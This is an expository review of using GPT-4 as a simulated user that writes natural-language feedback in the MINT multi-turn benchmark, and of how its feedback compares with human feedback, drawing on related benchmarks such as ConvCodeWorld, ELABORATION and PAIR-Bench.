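# GPT-4 as a simulated user: natural-language feedback in multi-turn evaluation, and how it differs from feedback by real people

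## How GPT-4 plays the user in a multi-turn benchmark

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Researchers have it talk with a second language model, the evaluated model, to measure how well that model performs over several exchanges. The simulated user may make a request, add a detail it had left out, or comment on the work so far. Its comments are natural-language feedback if they are in ordinary words rather than a score or a bare "right" or "wrong".

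Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, short for multi-turn interaction, a benchmark centered on natural-language feedback written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Whether a model that does well with GPT-4's comments would also do well with comments from real people depends a good deal on what GPT-4 does in the benchmark.

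### What a single turn leaves out

A typical benchmark asks a model one question and checks its answer, but people mostly use chatbots for longer exchanges. Wang and colleagues looked at 94,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share on ShareGPT, and about 73% had more than one turn. People who share their chats may not be typical, but the figure would have to be far off for most conversations to be single-turn. In a longer conversation, a model has to make use of the person's later messages, which a single-turn benchmark doesn't test.

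*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits instructions from single-turn benchmarks into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o mini, first asks only how long he needs to get ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received the same information in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, commit to an early answer, and keep relying on it even after receiving the real details.

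Laban and colleagues chose a simulated user because it is scalable and reproducible. They write that the resulting conversations do not represent real ones, since every conversation ends with all the necessary facts revealed and the simulated user never goes off topic. They take their result as a finding about models, and expect the drop in performance with real people to be bigger if anything. Their simulated user has to reveal information in pieces, but needs to imitate little else about human behaviour. A simulated user that comments on somebody's work also has to judge the work and put that judgement into words.

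### A precursor that wrote feedback for training

Simulated feedback is older than MINT. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that turn an English question into a database query. The person asking usually cannot read the query, so the program explains it in plain words. The person then writes a sentence about what is wrong, and a correction model tries to repair the query. Training the correction model requires thousands of these sentences. An earlier team had hired ten crowd workers to write them, at six minutes per sentence.

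Yan and colleagues trained T5, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4, on the crowd workers' sentences to write similar ones. Their simulator had access to the correct query. The best version took a stiff, template-made description of the needed changes and rephrased it as a person might. They then added about 2,400 simulated comments on one program's mistakes to the correction model's training data. The model fully corrected 29.2% of that program's mistakes, up from 25.7%. When they added the template sentences instead, the figure stayed at 25.7%. They suspect that the templates describe errors in a way real users don't, which makes it harder for the model to learn to interpret real users' comments. If so, the wording of a comment matters as well as the correction it contains.

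One feature of this design is easy to overlook. Yan and colleagues tested the correction model on comments that people had written. Had the simulated comments been badly unlike human ones, the test would have had a chance of exposing it. MINT has the simulated comments in the test itself, so its scores contain no such check. (Wang and colleagues did run a separate comparison with human-written comments.)

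### Tasks, turns and the two kinds of user

Wang and colleagues selected 586 problems from the 29,307 in eight existing datasets. Of these, 316 are reasoning problems: school and competition mathematics, applications of theorems, exam questions, and questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles. Another 136 require a short Python program. The remaining 134 take place in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, where the evaluated model has to carry out tasks such as finding a lettuce, washing it and putting it on the dining table.

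The benchmark includes only problems meant to need several turns. It leaves out any problem that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (GPT-3.5 from here on) finished within two turns, as well as multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, which are too easy to guess. It also leaves out some whole subjects, such as philosophy, which the paper describes as needing basic knowledge and little interaction.

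Every problem kept in MINT has a ground truth, a known correct solution or end state that a program can check the answer against. MINT therefore contains no value-laden tasks, where informed people can disagree about a good answer because they weigh goals differently. The paper warns that GPT-4 may simulate feedback poorly in areas such as policy-making, but the benchmark doesn't include such tasks.

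In each run, the evaluated model has five turns and may propose up to two solutions. In each turn, it may write out its reasoning, and then it either runs Python code or proposes a solution. The code can call a few tools, such as a Wikipedia search for the reasoning problems or commands for walking around and opening cupboards in the household. The next message shows the code's output or error and how many turns and proposals remain. The run ends when a proposal is correct, both proposals have failed or the turns are used up. The trajectory is the complete record of the attempt, including the model's turns, the tool outputs and any feedback.

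Without GPT-4, the user's only feedback is the sentence "Your answer is wrong" after a failed proposal. Wang and colleagues call this the lazy user. They have in mind problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, where a person can see that the result is wrong but can't say why. The evaluated model can use this feedback at most once, because a second wrong proposal ends the run.

GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) plays the informative user. It comments after every turn, including turns in which the evaluated model has only run code. The lazy user's sentence remains, so GPT-4's comments supplement a right-or-wrong signal that comes from the ground truth and is always accurate.

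### Success rate and feedback gain

The success rate is the share of tasks that a model solves within the allowed number of turns. Wang and colleagues write it $SR_k$ for a limit of $k$ turns. The feedback gain is the success rate with GPT-4's comments minus the success rate without them, both at five turns:

$$\Delta_{\text{feedback}} = SR_5^{\text{feedback}} - SR_5$$

GPT-3.5 solved 36.2% of the tasks with the lazy user and 51.4% with GPT-4's comments, a feedback gain of 15.2 percentage points. Across the 20 models in the main evaluation, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 17.2 points. Wang and colleagues also evaluated GPT-4, which solved slightly fewer tasks with its own comments (68.8%) than without them (69.5%).

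A model can gain a lot from feedback and still perform poorly. The model that gained 17.2 points was a small version of CodeLLaMA, Meta's programming model, and it solved only about a quarter of the tasks even with GPT-4's comments. Household tasks make up less than a quarter of the benchmark but accounted for about 10 of the 17 points. The model's success rate rose by 45.5 points on those tasks, compared with 8 or 9 in reasoning and coding.

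The number of turns and the presence of comments can both change which model looks best. These are the success rates of three commercial models from 2023, in per cent:

| Model | One turn | Five turns, lazy user | Five turns, GPT-4's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 26.4 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 12.1 | 45.9 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2.7 | 36.2 | 51.4 |

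Claude 2 is far ahead after one turn but six points behind Claude Instant 1 after five. With GPT-4's comments, it also falls behind GPT-3.5. The comparison with GPT-3.5 calls for caution, though. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to filter out easy problems, so its one-turn score was almost bound to be low, and its final lead over Claude 2 is only about eight tasks out of 586. The reversal between the two Claude models is more reliable, at about 35 tasks, and is a better argument for testing over several turns.

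### What the prompt asks GPT-4 to be

GPT-4 plays the user by following a single prompt, which Wang and colleagues print in full. The prompt first tells GPT-4 that it is "an expert tasked with evaluating and providing feedback on an assistant's performance". It then provides an example of an expert at work, a description of the tools and the trajectory so far. The next part is a slot for the correct solution, with an instruction not to disclose it to the assistant. By default, the slot contains "NOT GIVEN". The prompt then asks GPT-4 to make concise, constructive comments and to act like a teacher, guiding the assistant towards understanding without giving the answer away. It ends with the label "Expert feedback:", after which GPT-4 writes its feedback.

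The evaluated model also sees the label "Expert feedback", which appears above each comment and below the output of the model's code. Most of the comments printed in the paper begin with "This is GOOD" or "This is BAD", wording that GPT-4 copied from the worked examples. GPT-4 sometimes refers to the evaluated model as "the assistant", as an examiner would in a report, whereas people don't usually address a chatbot that way.

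GPT-4 plays a patient tutor who reads every line of code and has no stake in the result. The prompt does not describe a user who needs something, such as a customer who wants a spreadsheet fixed by noon, knows roughly what it should look like, and might get annoyed at the third failure, remember a requirement late or simply leave. Wang and colleagues likewise compare their informative user to "a patient teacher", and their example is a technically skilled user who understands how to solve the problem. But the abstract refers more generally to users' feedback simulated by GPT-4, so someone who reads only the abstract could think the feedback gain measures how models respond to users in general, when it measures how they respond to tutoring. Most real users probably fall somewhere between the tutor and the lazy user, and MINT does not simulate anyone in that range.

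Withholding the solution makes the tutor more like a human helper, who often doesn't know the answer either. It also makes the tutor fallible. Left to itself, GPT-4 solved 69.5% of these tasks within five turns. So in roughly three tasks out of ten it was commenting on a problem that it failed to solve on its own. (Spotting a mistake can be easier than finding a solution, so its comments need not be wrong that often.)

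### The cubic equation

The paper's appendix has a complete trajectory in which one can watch this happen. GPT-3.5 is the evaluated model. The task is to find the product of the three roots of

$$x^3 - 3x - 5 = 0.$$

One of Vieta's formulas gives the product of the roots of a cubic $ax^3 + bx^2 + cx + d$ as $-d/a$. Here $a = 1$ and $d = -5$, so the answer is 5.

GPT-3.5 recalled the rule correctly, but its code used $d = 5$ instead of $d = -5$, so the program printed −5. GPT-4 commented that this was good, that GPT-3.5 had applied Vieta's formulas correctly and that it could now submit. GPT-3.5 submitted −5, which the checker marked wrong, and had one proposal left.

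GPT-4's second comment reversed its first and attributed the error to the formula, which it said should be $(-1)^n k/a$, where $n$ is the degree of the equation and $k$ the constant term, instead of $-d/a$. For a cubic, $n$ is 3 and $(-1)^3$ is −1, so the two formulas are the same and the original needed no correction. GPT-4 never mentioned the lost minus sign. But it filled in the values, $n = 3$, $k = -5$ and $a = 1$, and wrote out the whole expression, $(-1)^3 \cdot \frac{-5}{1}$, leaving only the arithmetic. GPT-3.5 copied the numbers into its code, got 5, received another "GOOD" and submitted. This counts as a success with feedback in the statistics.

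The tutor approved a wrong answer, found the fault only after the checker had reported one, explained it wrongly and, against its instructions, nearly gave away the solution. The help still worked. Someone who had asked the question because they wanted to know the answer could not have written that second comment, though a mathematics teacher could have, and might also have made the first mistake. It is impossible to tell from this one run whether GPT-3.5 would have spotted the sign by itself if told only "Your answer is wrong".

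In a second trajectory in the appendix, the model Vicuna-13B kept putting stray backslashes into the name of a Python function, so the code would not run. GPT-4 pointed this out four times, politely and at length. Its fourth comment repeats the third almost word for word, including a complaint about the program's logic, although Vicuna had already rewritten the logic as GPT-4 had asked in the third. Real users vary more in how they respond, and some would have deleted the backslashes themselves.

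These two trajectories, out of thousands, can't show how often GPT-4 goes wrong. They do show that a gain from feedback can reflect a mix of good advice, bad advice, and leaked answers.

### Money, time and a model that has gone

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for not using people. Human commentators apply inconsistent standards, so two teams evaluating the same model could get different scores. People are also expensive. Their annotators took an average of 96 seconds to write each comment, which comes to about 90 cents at the mean American private-sector wage of August 2023, $33.82 an hour.

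Evaluating one model with GPT-4's comments cost about $100, nearly all of it for the text that GPT-4 had to read (some three million tokens, or word fragments). The paper estimates that this is roughly 7% of the human price, which would then be around $1,400 per model, or some 41 hours of work, and about $28,000 for 20 models. A large company could easily afford that, but the paper is concerned with academic and open-source groups, which could not, and which may well have to choose between a simulated user and none.

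The reproducibility argument has held up less well, because it requires gpt-4-0613 to remain available. In a notice dated 22 April 2026 on its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI set the model's shutdown for 23 October 2026 and named gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute. A later version of the page, with notices up to 10 November, no longer lists gpt-4-0613 among the coming shutdowns, as expected after the shutdown date. Once a model is shut down, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange continued access through dedicated capacity, but that is hardly a solution for the small research groups that MINT was meant to help.

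The version of GPT-3.5 that filtered the tasks was shut down earlier, on 13 September 2024, according to a developer's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The GPT-4o mini model used in the snowball conversations is due to be shut down on 14 January 2027.

The published scores still stand, and Wang and colleagues released the outputs of all the models they evaluated, so anyone can study the old comments. But nobody can add a new model to the table on the same terms through the standard interface any more. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model would change the test, because Wang and colleagues found, when they tried other commentators, that the gain depends heavily on who comments. A human panel has the same problem, since one cannot hire the same people in the same state of mind three years later, but a simulated user was supposed to avoid it. An open-weight model would avoid it, because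 every laboratory can keep its own copy.

### Three things "stand in" can mean

Whether GPT-4 can stand in for real users has no single answer, because people who ask it want different things.

When the goal is for GPT-4 to write like real users, researchers compare its comments with theirs on length, tone and content, or test whether a reader can tell them apart. Fidelity is how closely the simulated user matches real users on a stated measure. The measure must be stated because a comment can have the right tone and the wrong content. Coverage is how much of the range of real users' responses the simulated user ever produces. A simulator that wrote the same believable sentence every time would look human in any single comparison but would cover almost none of that range. One good test of coverage is pushback, meaning a user turn that doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or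 insists on the user's own position. GPT-4 as tutor does reject bad work, but it has no position of its own to insist on.

For a benchmark, it may not matter that GPT-4 sounds like an examiner, as long as models solve as many tasks with its comments as with human ones. One way to measure this is to sort the tasks into groups, find the gap in each group between the success rates with simulated and real users, and average the gaps regardless of sign. This average is called the calibration error. If a model solved 60% of the coding tasks with the simulated user and 50% with people, and 40% and 44% of the reasoning tasks, respectively, the calibration error would be 7 points. The tasks are grouped because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall success rates, which would differ by less than 7 points here.

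The text of a comment does not always show how much it will help. A clumsy comment may help as much as a natural one if it contains the right hint. But the template sentences of Yan and colleagues contained the right corrections and were still useless as additional training data, apparently because of their wording.

Someone choosing a model or a training method only needs GPT-4's feedback to lead to the same conclusions about which models are good as real users' feedback would. Even a large calibration error can leave those conclusions unchanged. If GPT-4's feedback added ten points too many to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same. But a small error can change the ranking if it affects some models more than others. If real users had raised Claude 2's score by two points more than GPT-4 did, and GPT-3.5's by no more than GPT-4 did, those two models would have changed places.

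One of MINT's more surprising findings is that further training on human preference ratings, the step that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant, mostly made models worse over several turns. With GPT-4's comments, Meta's largest LLaMA-2 model solved 35.3% of the tasks before this training and 26.6% after it. The gap was about the same with the lazy user, so GPT-4's comments can't fully explain it. Still, the test didn't measure how well models respond to ordinary people, which is what this training is meant to improve.

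## GPT-4 feedback and human-written feedback side by side

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with comments that people had written at the same point in the same attempt. Annotators judged GPT-4's comments far more helpful than the human ones. But when GPT-3.5 carried on from that point with one comment or the other, it solved nearly the same number of tasks with either.

### Two writers and two judges

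The comparison used trajectories from eight of the evaluated models, with two trajectories per task. Wang and colleagues dropped those in which the model succeeded on its first turn, since it needed no feedback, which left 113. They probably dropped 15, because two trajectories for each of eight models on each of eight datasets would make 128. They then cut off each remaining trajectory after a randomly chosen turn.

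Two annotators, A and B, divided the trajectories between them. For each one, they read what had happened so far and wrote a single comment "as if interacting with ChatGPT". Two others, C and D, then judged whether this comment or GPT-4's was more helpful (more likely to help the model succeed at the task) and which was more human-like (closer to the way people write). They could also call the two equal. The counts below are the whole numbers out of 113 that fit the percentages in the paper.

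| Verdict | Helpful | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comment better | 62 (54.9%) | 25 (22.1%) |
| Equal | 41 (36.3%) | 79 (69.9%) |
| Person's comment better | 10 (8.8%) | 9 (8.0%) |

GPT-4's lead of 62 to 10 in helpfulness is too large to be due to chance, but the instructions might explain some of it. GPT-4 was prompted to act as an expert who teaches, whereas A and B were supposed to write as they would to a chatbot. A and B also spent only a minute or two on each comment, though the material included competition mathematics. People who were given ten minutes per comment and asked to tutor might have done better.

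GPT-4's lead on helpfulness is also awkward for anyone who wants it to resemble users, because it is evidence that GPT-4's feedback differs from people's. If its comments had been like those of A and B, the judges would have preferred each side about equally often.

Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators C and D. The percentages are consistent with one verdict per pair, so C and D probably split the pairs between them. If they did, we don't know whether they would have agreed on which comments were helpful. The paper also doesn't say how well any of the four annotators knew the subjects.

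### Where 91.2% and 92% come from

The paper's main text combines the ties with GPT-4's wins. For helpfulness, this means 91.2% of GPT-4's comments (54.9% + 36.3%) were at least as helpful as the human ones. That summary is fair, but it doesn't show how many of the verdicts were ties.

For human-likeness, the same sum is 22.1 + 69.9 = 92.0%. Wang and colleagues write that annotators considered 92% of GPT-4's comments human-like, and that these comments are therefore hard to tell from human feedback. But C and D only decided which of two comments was more human-like, so if both sounded stilted, the pair was a tie and GPT-4's comment still counted toward the 92%. By the same rule, only 77.9% of the human-written comments would count as human-like.

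A judge who chose a tie may still have been able to tell which comment GPT-4 wrote. The judge could learn to recognise GPT-4's stock openings, such as "This is BAD", and still find the rest of the comment as natural as the human one. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether they hid the source of the comments from C and D.

In the 34 pairs where the judges saw a difference, they rated GPT-4's feedback as more human in 25 and the human-written feedback in 9. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times, so the judges were responding to some difference between the two. Perhaps they took careful writing as a human trait.

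Testing whether people can tell the two apart requires asking them who wrote each comment and comparing their answers with guessing. *SimSpark* (2025), a simulation of social media users, included a similar test, in which 25 participants found it difficult to distinguish simulated users from real ones. Other participants were more likely to spot simulated users that lacked some of the system's features, such as a daily life, so the test could expose a poor imitation. Researchers have since run similar tests on simulated chatbot users. In the MINT comparison, C and D's answers could not be marked right or wrong.

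### One comment, then GPT-3.5 continues

Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue each trajectory after either the human comment or GPT-4's, and measured how often it solved the task, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is helpful. It succeeded in 32.7% of cases with the human comment and 33.6% with GPT-4's. If they used all 113 trajectories, as the percentages suggest, that is 37 successes against 38.

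They give no margin of error, but the published figures allow a rough one. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

$$0.9 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.327 \times 0.673}{113} + \frac{0.336 \times 0.664}{113}} \approx 0.9 \pm 12.$$

The result is therefore compatible with advantages ranging from 11 points for the human comments to 13 points for GPT-4's. Both sets of runs started from the same trajectories, so the real interval may be narrower. For example, if GPT-3.5 solved 10 tasks only with the human comment and 11 only with GPT-4's, the margin of error would be about 8 points. The paper doesn't report these counts. Even a narrower interval wouldn't account for differences between writers, since only two people wrote the human comments and two others might have written much better or worse ones.

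A margin of 12 points is large compared with the 15.2 points that GPT-3.5 gained in the benchmark from comments after every turn. A single comment presumably helps less, so the experiment could easily have missed a big difference between good and mediocre comments. By the same formula, cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 1,900 trajectories, and the human comments would cost about $1,700.

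There was also no third set of runs in which GPT-3.5 continued without any comment. Some attempts would have succeeded without one, and others would probably have failed whatever the comment. If most attempts fell into those two groups, the percentages would be similar whatever people or GPT-4 had written. GPT-3.5's score with the lazy user can't replace those missing runs, because in this comparison GPT-3.5 was finishing work that several different models had begun, with however many turns remained.

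In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model plant an error in a good answer and write a comment on it, then asked other models to revise the answer with or without the comment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. If they had tested only Gemini and compared two kinds of comment without a no-comment run, they would mostly have measured what Gemini could do alone.

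GPT-4's single comments in MINT probably did help. In *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a programming benchmark, one round of comments from the same version of GPT-4 raised that model's own success rate from 46.0% to 65.1%, though some of the increase may come from having a second try. How much a comment from A or B helped is unknown.

The human runs apparently also included GPT-4's earlier comments, since Wang and colleagues describe removing only what came after the chosen turn. A and B would have read those comments before writing their own, and GPT-3.5 would have received them in both sets of runs. Both effects would tend to make the results more alike.

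### Helpful to a reader, helpful to a model

C and D preferred GPT-4's comments by 62 to 10, yet those comments led to only one more solved task. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real advantage. GPT-3.5 may have been too weak to use the better advice, or may have had too few turns left to use it. C and D may also have been poor judges of what helps a language model, because a clear, thorough comment looks helpful to a reader even if pointing out a missing minus sign would have been enough.

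Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar gap between judged quality and effect. In cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the planted error, they asked a stronger Gemini model to choose the better revision. It chose the corrected one 80.9% of the time when Qwen made the revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash did. Their judge was a language model comparing answers, whereas C and D were people comparing comments, so the two findings are only loosely comparable. Still, the result is a reason to give more weight to solved tasks than to judges' verdicts. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites Li and Ji, who also argue for judging simulations by their effects.

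Wang and colleagues ran the right kind of experiment, but it supports only a narrow claim, that a single comment from GPT-4 is roughly comparable to a single comment from a paid annotator, for one model, on tasks with a checkable answer. Neither A nor B needed the answer for anything. They also never had to respond to what GPT-3.5 did with their advice, so they had no occasion to lose patience, change their minds or notice that they had been wrong. Experiments in which people hold whole conversations with a model can capture some of these reactions.

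### Five students and harder problems

In a later comparison, feedback from people helped much more than feedback from a model. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, on 300 programming-contest problems published after its training data ended. GPT-4-Turbo solved 33% by itself. OpenAI's o1-mini then acted as the user and looked for bugs, and its comments and the compiler's error messages raised the success rate to 38%. When five computer science graduate students then wrote comments on the errors, without editing the code themselves, the rate rose to 62%.

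The students joined after o1-mini had finished, so the two had different starting points. The students also commented for up to ten rounds per problem and may have consulted the correct solutions that the dataset includes as a reference for human helpers. But the gap is far bigger than any in MINT, and Yang and colleagues have evidence of its cause. Only 23% of the bugs that o1-mini reported were real, compared with 81% for the students. Given an accurate report, GPT-4-Turbo fixed the bug 75% of the time when the report came from o1-mini and 87% of the time when it came from a student. Most of the students' advantage therefore seems to come from finding real bugs, and little of it from how they described them.

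o1-mini was a bad judge of another model's code, even though the problems were not far beyond its ability. It could solve 59% of the newer problems in the full dataset when it worked on them itself.

In a smaller experiment with 60 problems, o1-mini had access to the correct solution and gave advice while GPT-4-Turbo was writing the code. The number of solved problems rose from 20 to 25 with this advice, and to 29 when human comments were added. Yang and colleagues attribute the modest human contribution to o1-mini already having the right answer. Whether a simulated user can match people may thus depend on how well it can tell good work from bad, and 113 single comments on MINT's tasks are not enough to show whether it can match them on harder tasks.

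### The case for a good tutor

Another defence of MINT is that a benchmark should provide a good tutor instead of an average user. A benchmark that measures how well a model uses advice needs advice worth using. A model may fail because an average user misled it, and the score then mixes the model's ability with the user's. On this view, the annotators' preference for GPT-4's comments counts in MINT's favour.

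Other researchers have chosen this role deliberately. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) gave its simulated user, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full question and a correct solution to bring it closer to an expert human user. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), a newer Claude model commented on an AI agent's work only during training, with instructions to act like an experienced human coach. The agent then took the test without the coach and did better in four of five fields than an agent that had no coach. The coach doesn't need to resemble a real user, because it plays no part in the test.

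Independent evidence suggests that a model of GPT-4's generation can find faults that people miss. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, people who reviewed ChatGPT's code with help from a critic based on GPT-4 outperformed those without it 60% of the time. This result fits the verdicts of C and D better than it fits o1-mini's record with the contest problems.

The defence is a good one for mathematics and programming, but weaker for tasks where success depends on the user's own taste. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms meant to infer a person's writing preferences. They looked useful with simulated participants but brought no benefit with real ones. People often revised the text by cutting parts of it without rephrasing anything. The algorithms had to learn what each person wanted, which even an excellent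 tutor wouldn't know.

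## What happens to scores when the simulated feedback is changed

Changing only the simulated user, while keeping the evaluated model and the tasks fixed, is a cheaper experiment than a comparison with people. The experiment can vary what the simulated user knows, how often it comments, how much it reveals, or which language model plays it. Scores change a lot when these things vary, so differences between GPT-4's comments and a real user's could affect them too.

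### Shorter and rarer comments

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on MINT with four versions of GPT-4's feedback. With the lazy user alone, it solved 35.9% of the tasks. (The main results give 36.2%. Solving 212 tasks would be 35.9% of 590 or 36.2% of 586.) The table shows how many percentage points each version added.

| GPT-4's feedback | Reasoning | Household | Coding | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
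| Comments on every turn, solution unknown (default) | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| Comments on every turn, solution known | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |
| Only "good" or "bad" | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Comments only on proposed solutions | +5.3 | +4.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |

Feedback that gave only a verdict, such as "bad", raised scores by 2.7 points, less than a fifth of the gain from the default feedback, which also included an explanation. Verdicts helped most in the household tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an early wrong action in these tasks can ruin the whole attempt, and that a verdict of "bad" makes the model turn back in time.

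When GPT-4 commented only on proposed solutions, GPT-3.5 could use at most one comment, as with the lazy user. In coding, this feedback led to one more solved task out of 136, whereas comments on every turn led to 13 more. Much of GPT-4's help in the standard benchmark therefore seems to come while GPT-3.5 is still trying things out. Many people who use a chatbot see only the finished answer and respond to that. Even if they wrote as expertly as GPT-4, they would be closer to the user who added 4.1 points than to the one who added 15.1.

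### When the correct solution does harm

Showing GPT-4 the ground truth lowered the overall gain from 15.1 points to 11.4, although the gain nearly doubled in coding and also rose in reasoning. In the household tasks, GPT-3.5 solved only 44 of 134 when GPT-4 had the solution, compared with 89 when GPT-4 did not have it and 56 with the lazy user, who gave no feedback.

The solution to a household task is a list of actions, but other sequences can also work. For example, the list might begin with going to the fridge, where the lettuce is, while the evaluated model looks on the countertop first. That is a sensible place to look, but it doesn't match the list. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing the two confused GPT-4 and made its advice worse, though they didn't test this.

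It can't be the whole explanation, since a program can also be written in many ways and the solution helped there. One difference is that a model can rewrite a program from scratch, whereas an action in a household task changes the situation, so the next step in the solution may no longer make sense. Whatever the reason, giving a simulated user more information doesn't always make its feedback more helpful.

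### Seven models comment on the same work

Wang and colleagues also kept GPT-3.5 as the evaluated model and had seven different models write the feedback.

| Feedback writer | Tasks it solves itself (%) | GPT-3.5's feedback gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5 | +15.2 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 45.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5, long-context version | 40.3 | −10.4 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B, base | 28.2 | +2.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, base | 26.4 | −0.5 |
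| LLaMA-2 70B, chat | 17.9 | −14.0 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B, instruct | 17.1 | +3.2 |

The model in the table that was worst at solving problems gave the second-best feedback, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities could be unrelated. The rank correlation between the columns, which would be 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders were unrelated, is about 0.3. With only seven models, the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. GPT-4 was by far the best at both, so skill at the task may well matter for feedback once a model has enough of it.

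The size of the differences is clearer than their cause. No feedback writer other than GPT-4 raised scores by more than 3.2 points, and two lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than ten. MINT's main finding, that all 20 models benefit from natural-language feedback, therefore applies specifically to feedback from GPT-4.

The paper doesn't explain why comments can lower scores so much. An undeserved "good" can lead the model to waste one of its two proposals, as with the cubic equation, and it may presumably abandon a correct answer after an undeserved "bad". The long-context version of GPT-3.5 is nearly the same model as the one it was advising, so its −10.4 is close to the effect of GPT-3.5 giving itself feedback.

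### An old tutor for a stronger model

GPT-4 scored 0.7 points lower with its own comments, a difference of about four tasks. That is too few to show that the comments did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. If GPT-4 couldn't help a model as good as itself, it would probably help today's much stronger models even less, and might lead them to abandon correct answers. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues evaluated no model stronger than GPT-4. If it is right, a low feedback gain for a new model in MINT would reflect the limits of GPT-4's feedback more than the new model's ability to use feedback.

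A less capable model can give useful feedback to a more capable one if it has information the other lacks. *ConvCodeWorld* tested this in programming by letting the models that gave feedback see the correct code. One comment from GPT-4 raised the score of the newer GPT-4o from 50.8% to 63.4%, and GPT-4 also improved a great deal with its own comments. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with comments from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, than with its own (65.8% against 64.2%).

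GPT-4's feedback may have helped partly by leaking the reference code. Its comments mentioned that code in 51.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o, though a comment can mention the code without copying it.

*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, compares two models that gave hints on 55 machine-learning and data-science projects. Although the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, had access to a reference solution, its hints improved most models' results only marginally. GPT-4.1-mini, which beats GPT-4o-mini on ordinary coding tests, did worse with these hints than alone. Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute this to both the weak hints and GPT-4.1-mini's trouble revising its work over several rounds.

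### Novices, experts and degrees of detail

GPT-4o plays two kinds of user in *ConvCodeWorld*. The expert sees the correct code, as above. The novice sees only what the compiler and the tests report, and puts it into words, sometimes with a guess about the cause. The benchmark combines them with different amounts of test output, which makes nine settings in all. These are the percentages of 1,140 programming problems that five of the models solved within ten rounds of feedback:

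| Evaluated model | No feedback | All test results | Test results and novice | Test results and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 83.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 39.3 | 41.1 | 49.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 83.7 |

GPT-4o leads DeepSeek-Coder by 30 points when both get only test results, but by 3 when a simulated expert also comments. Comments from a simulated novice add only two points for the GPT models, which can interpret test results on their own, but about ten for the small models. CodeQwen scores slightly higher than Llama with test results alone and lower when either the novice or the expert comments, so choosing between them requires knowing who will use the model.

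Adding more feedback can lower scores. Qwen1.5 32B solved 75.9% of the problems with expert feedback alone, but 57.1% when it also received the test results. *ConvCodeWorld* attributes this to weaker models struggling with complex feedback.

The form of a comment affects scores even when the simulated user's knowledge stays the same. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, the evaluated model received only a one-sentence summary of each problem and depended on the simulated user for the details. On one set of 70 problems, the ten models passed an average of 65.5% of the test cases when the user wrote a paragraph, 61.1% when it wrote a sentence, and 18.3% when it reworded the question at about the same length. With no user, the models did better than that, reaching 27.4% by criticising their own work. Real people also reword their questions when an answer disappoints them.

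Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, object to leaving the amount of detail to the commentator. In one run it may hit on the decisive hint, and in the next it may say something vague about a side issue, so the same model can get different scores on the same problem. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, therefore has six levels of hint. At the first level, the model learns only that its output is too large, say. At the second, it learns that this happens when the input contains duplicates, at the fourth which loop is probably at fault, and at the sixth roughly how to change it. Hints start at the first level, become more explicit after a failed repair and less explicit after a successful one. The benchmark rejects any hint that reveals too much for its level. (Miao and colleagues, in *RECODE-H* (2026), use five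 levels for a similar purpose.)

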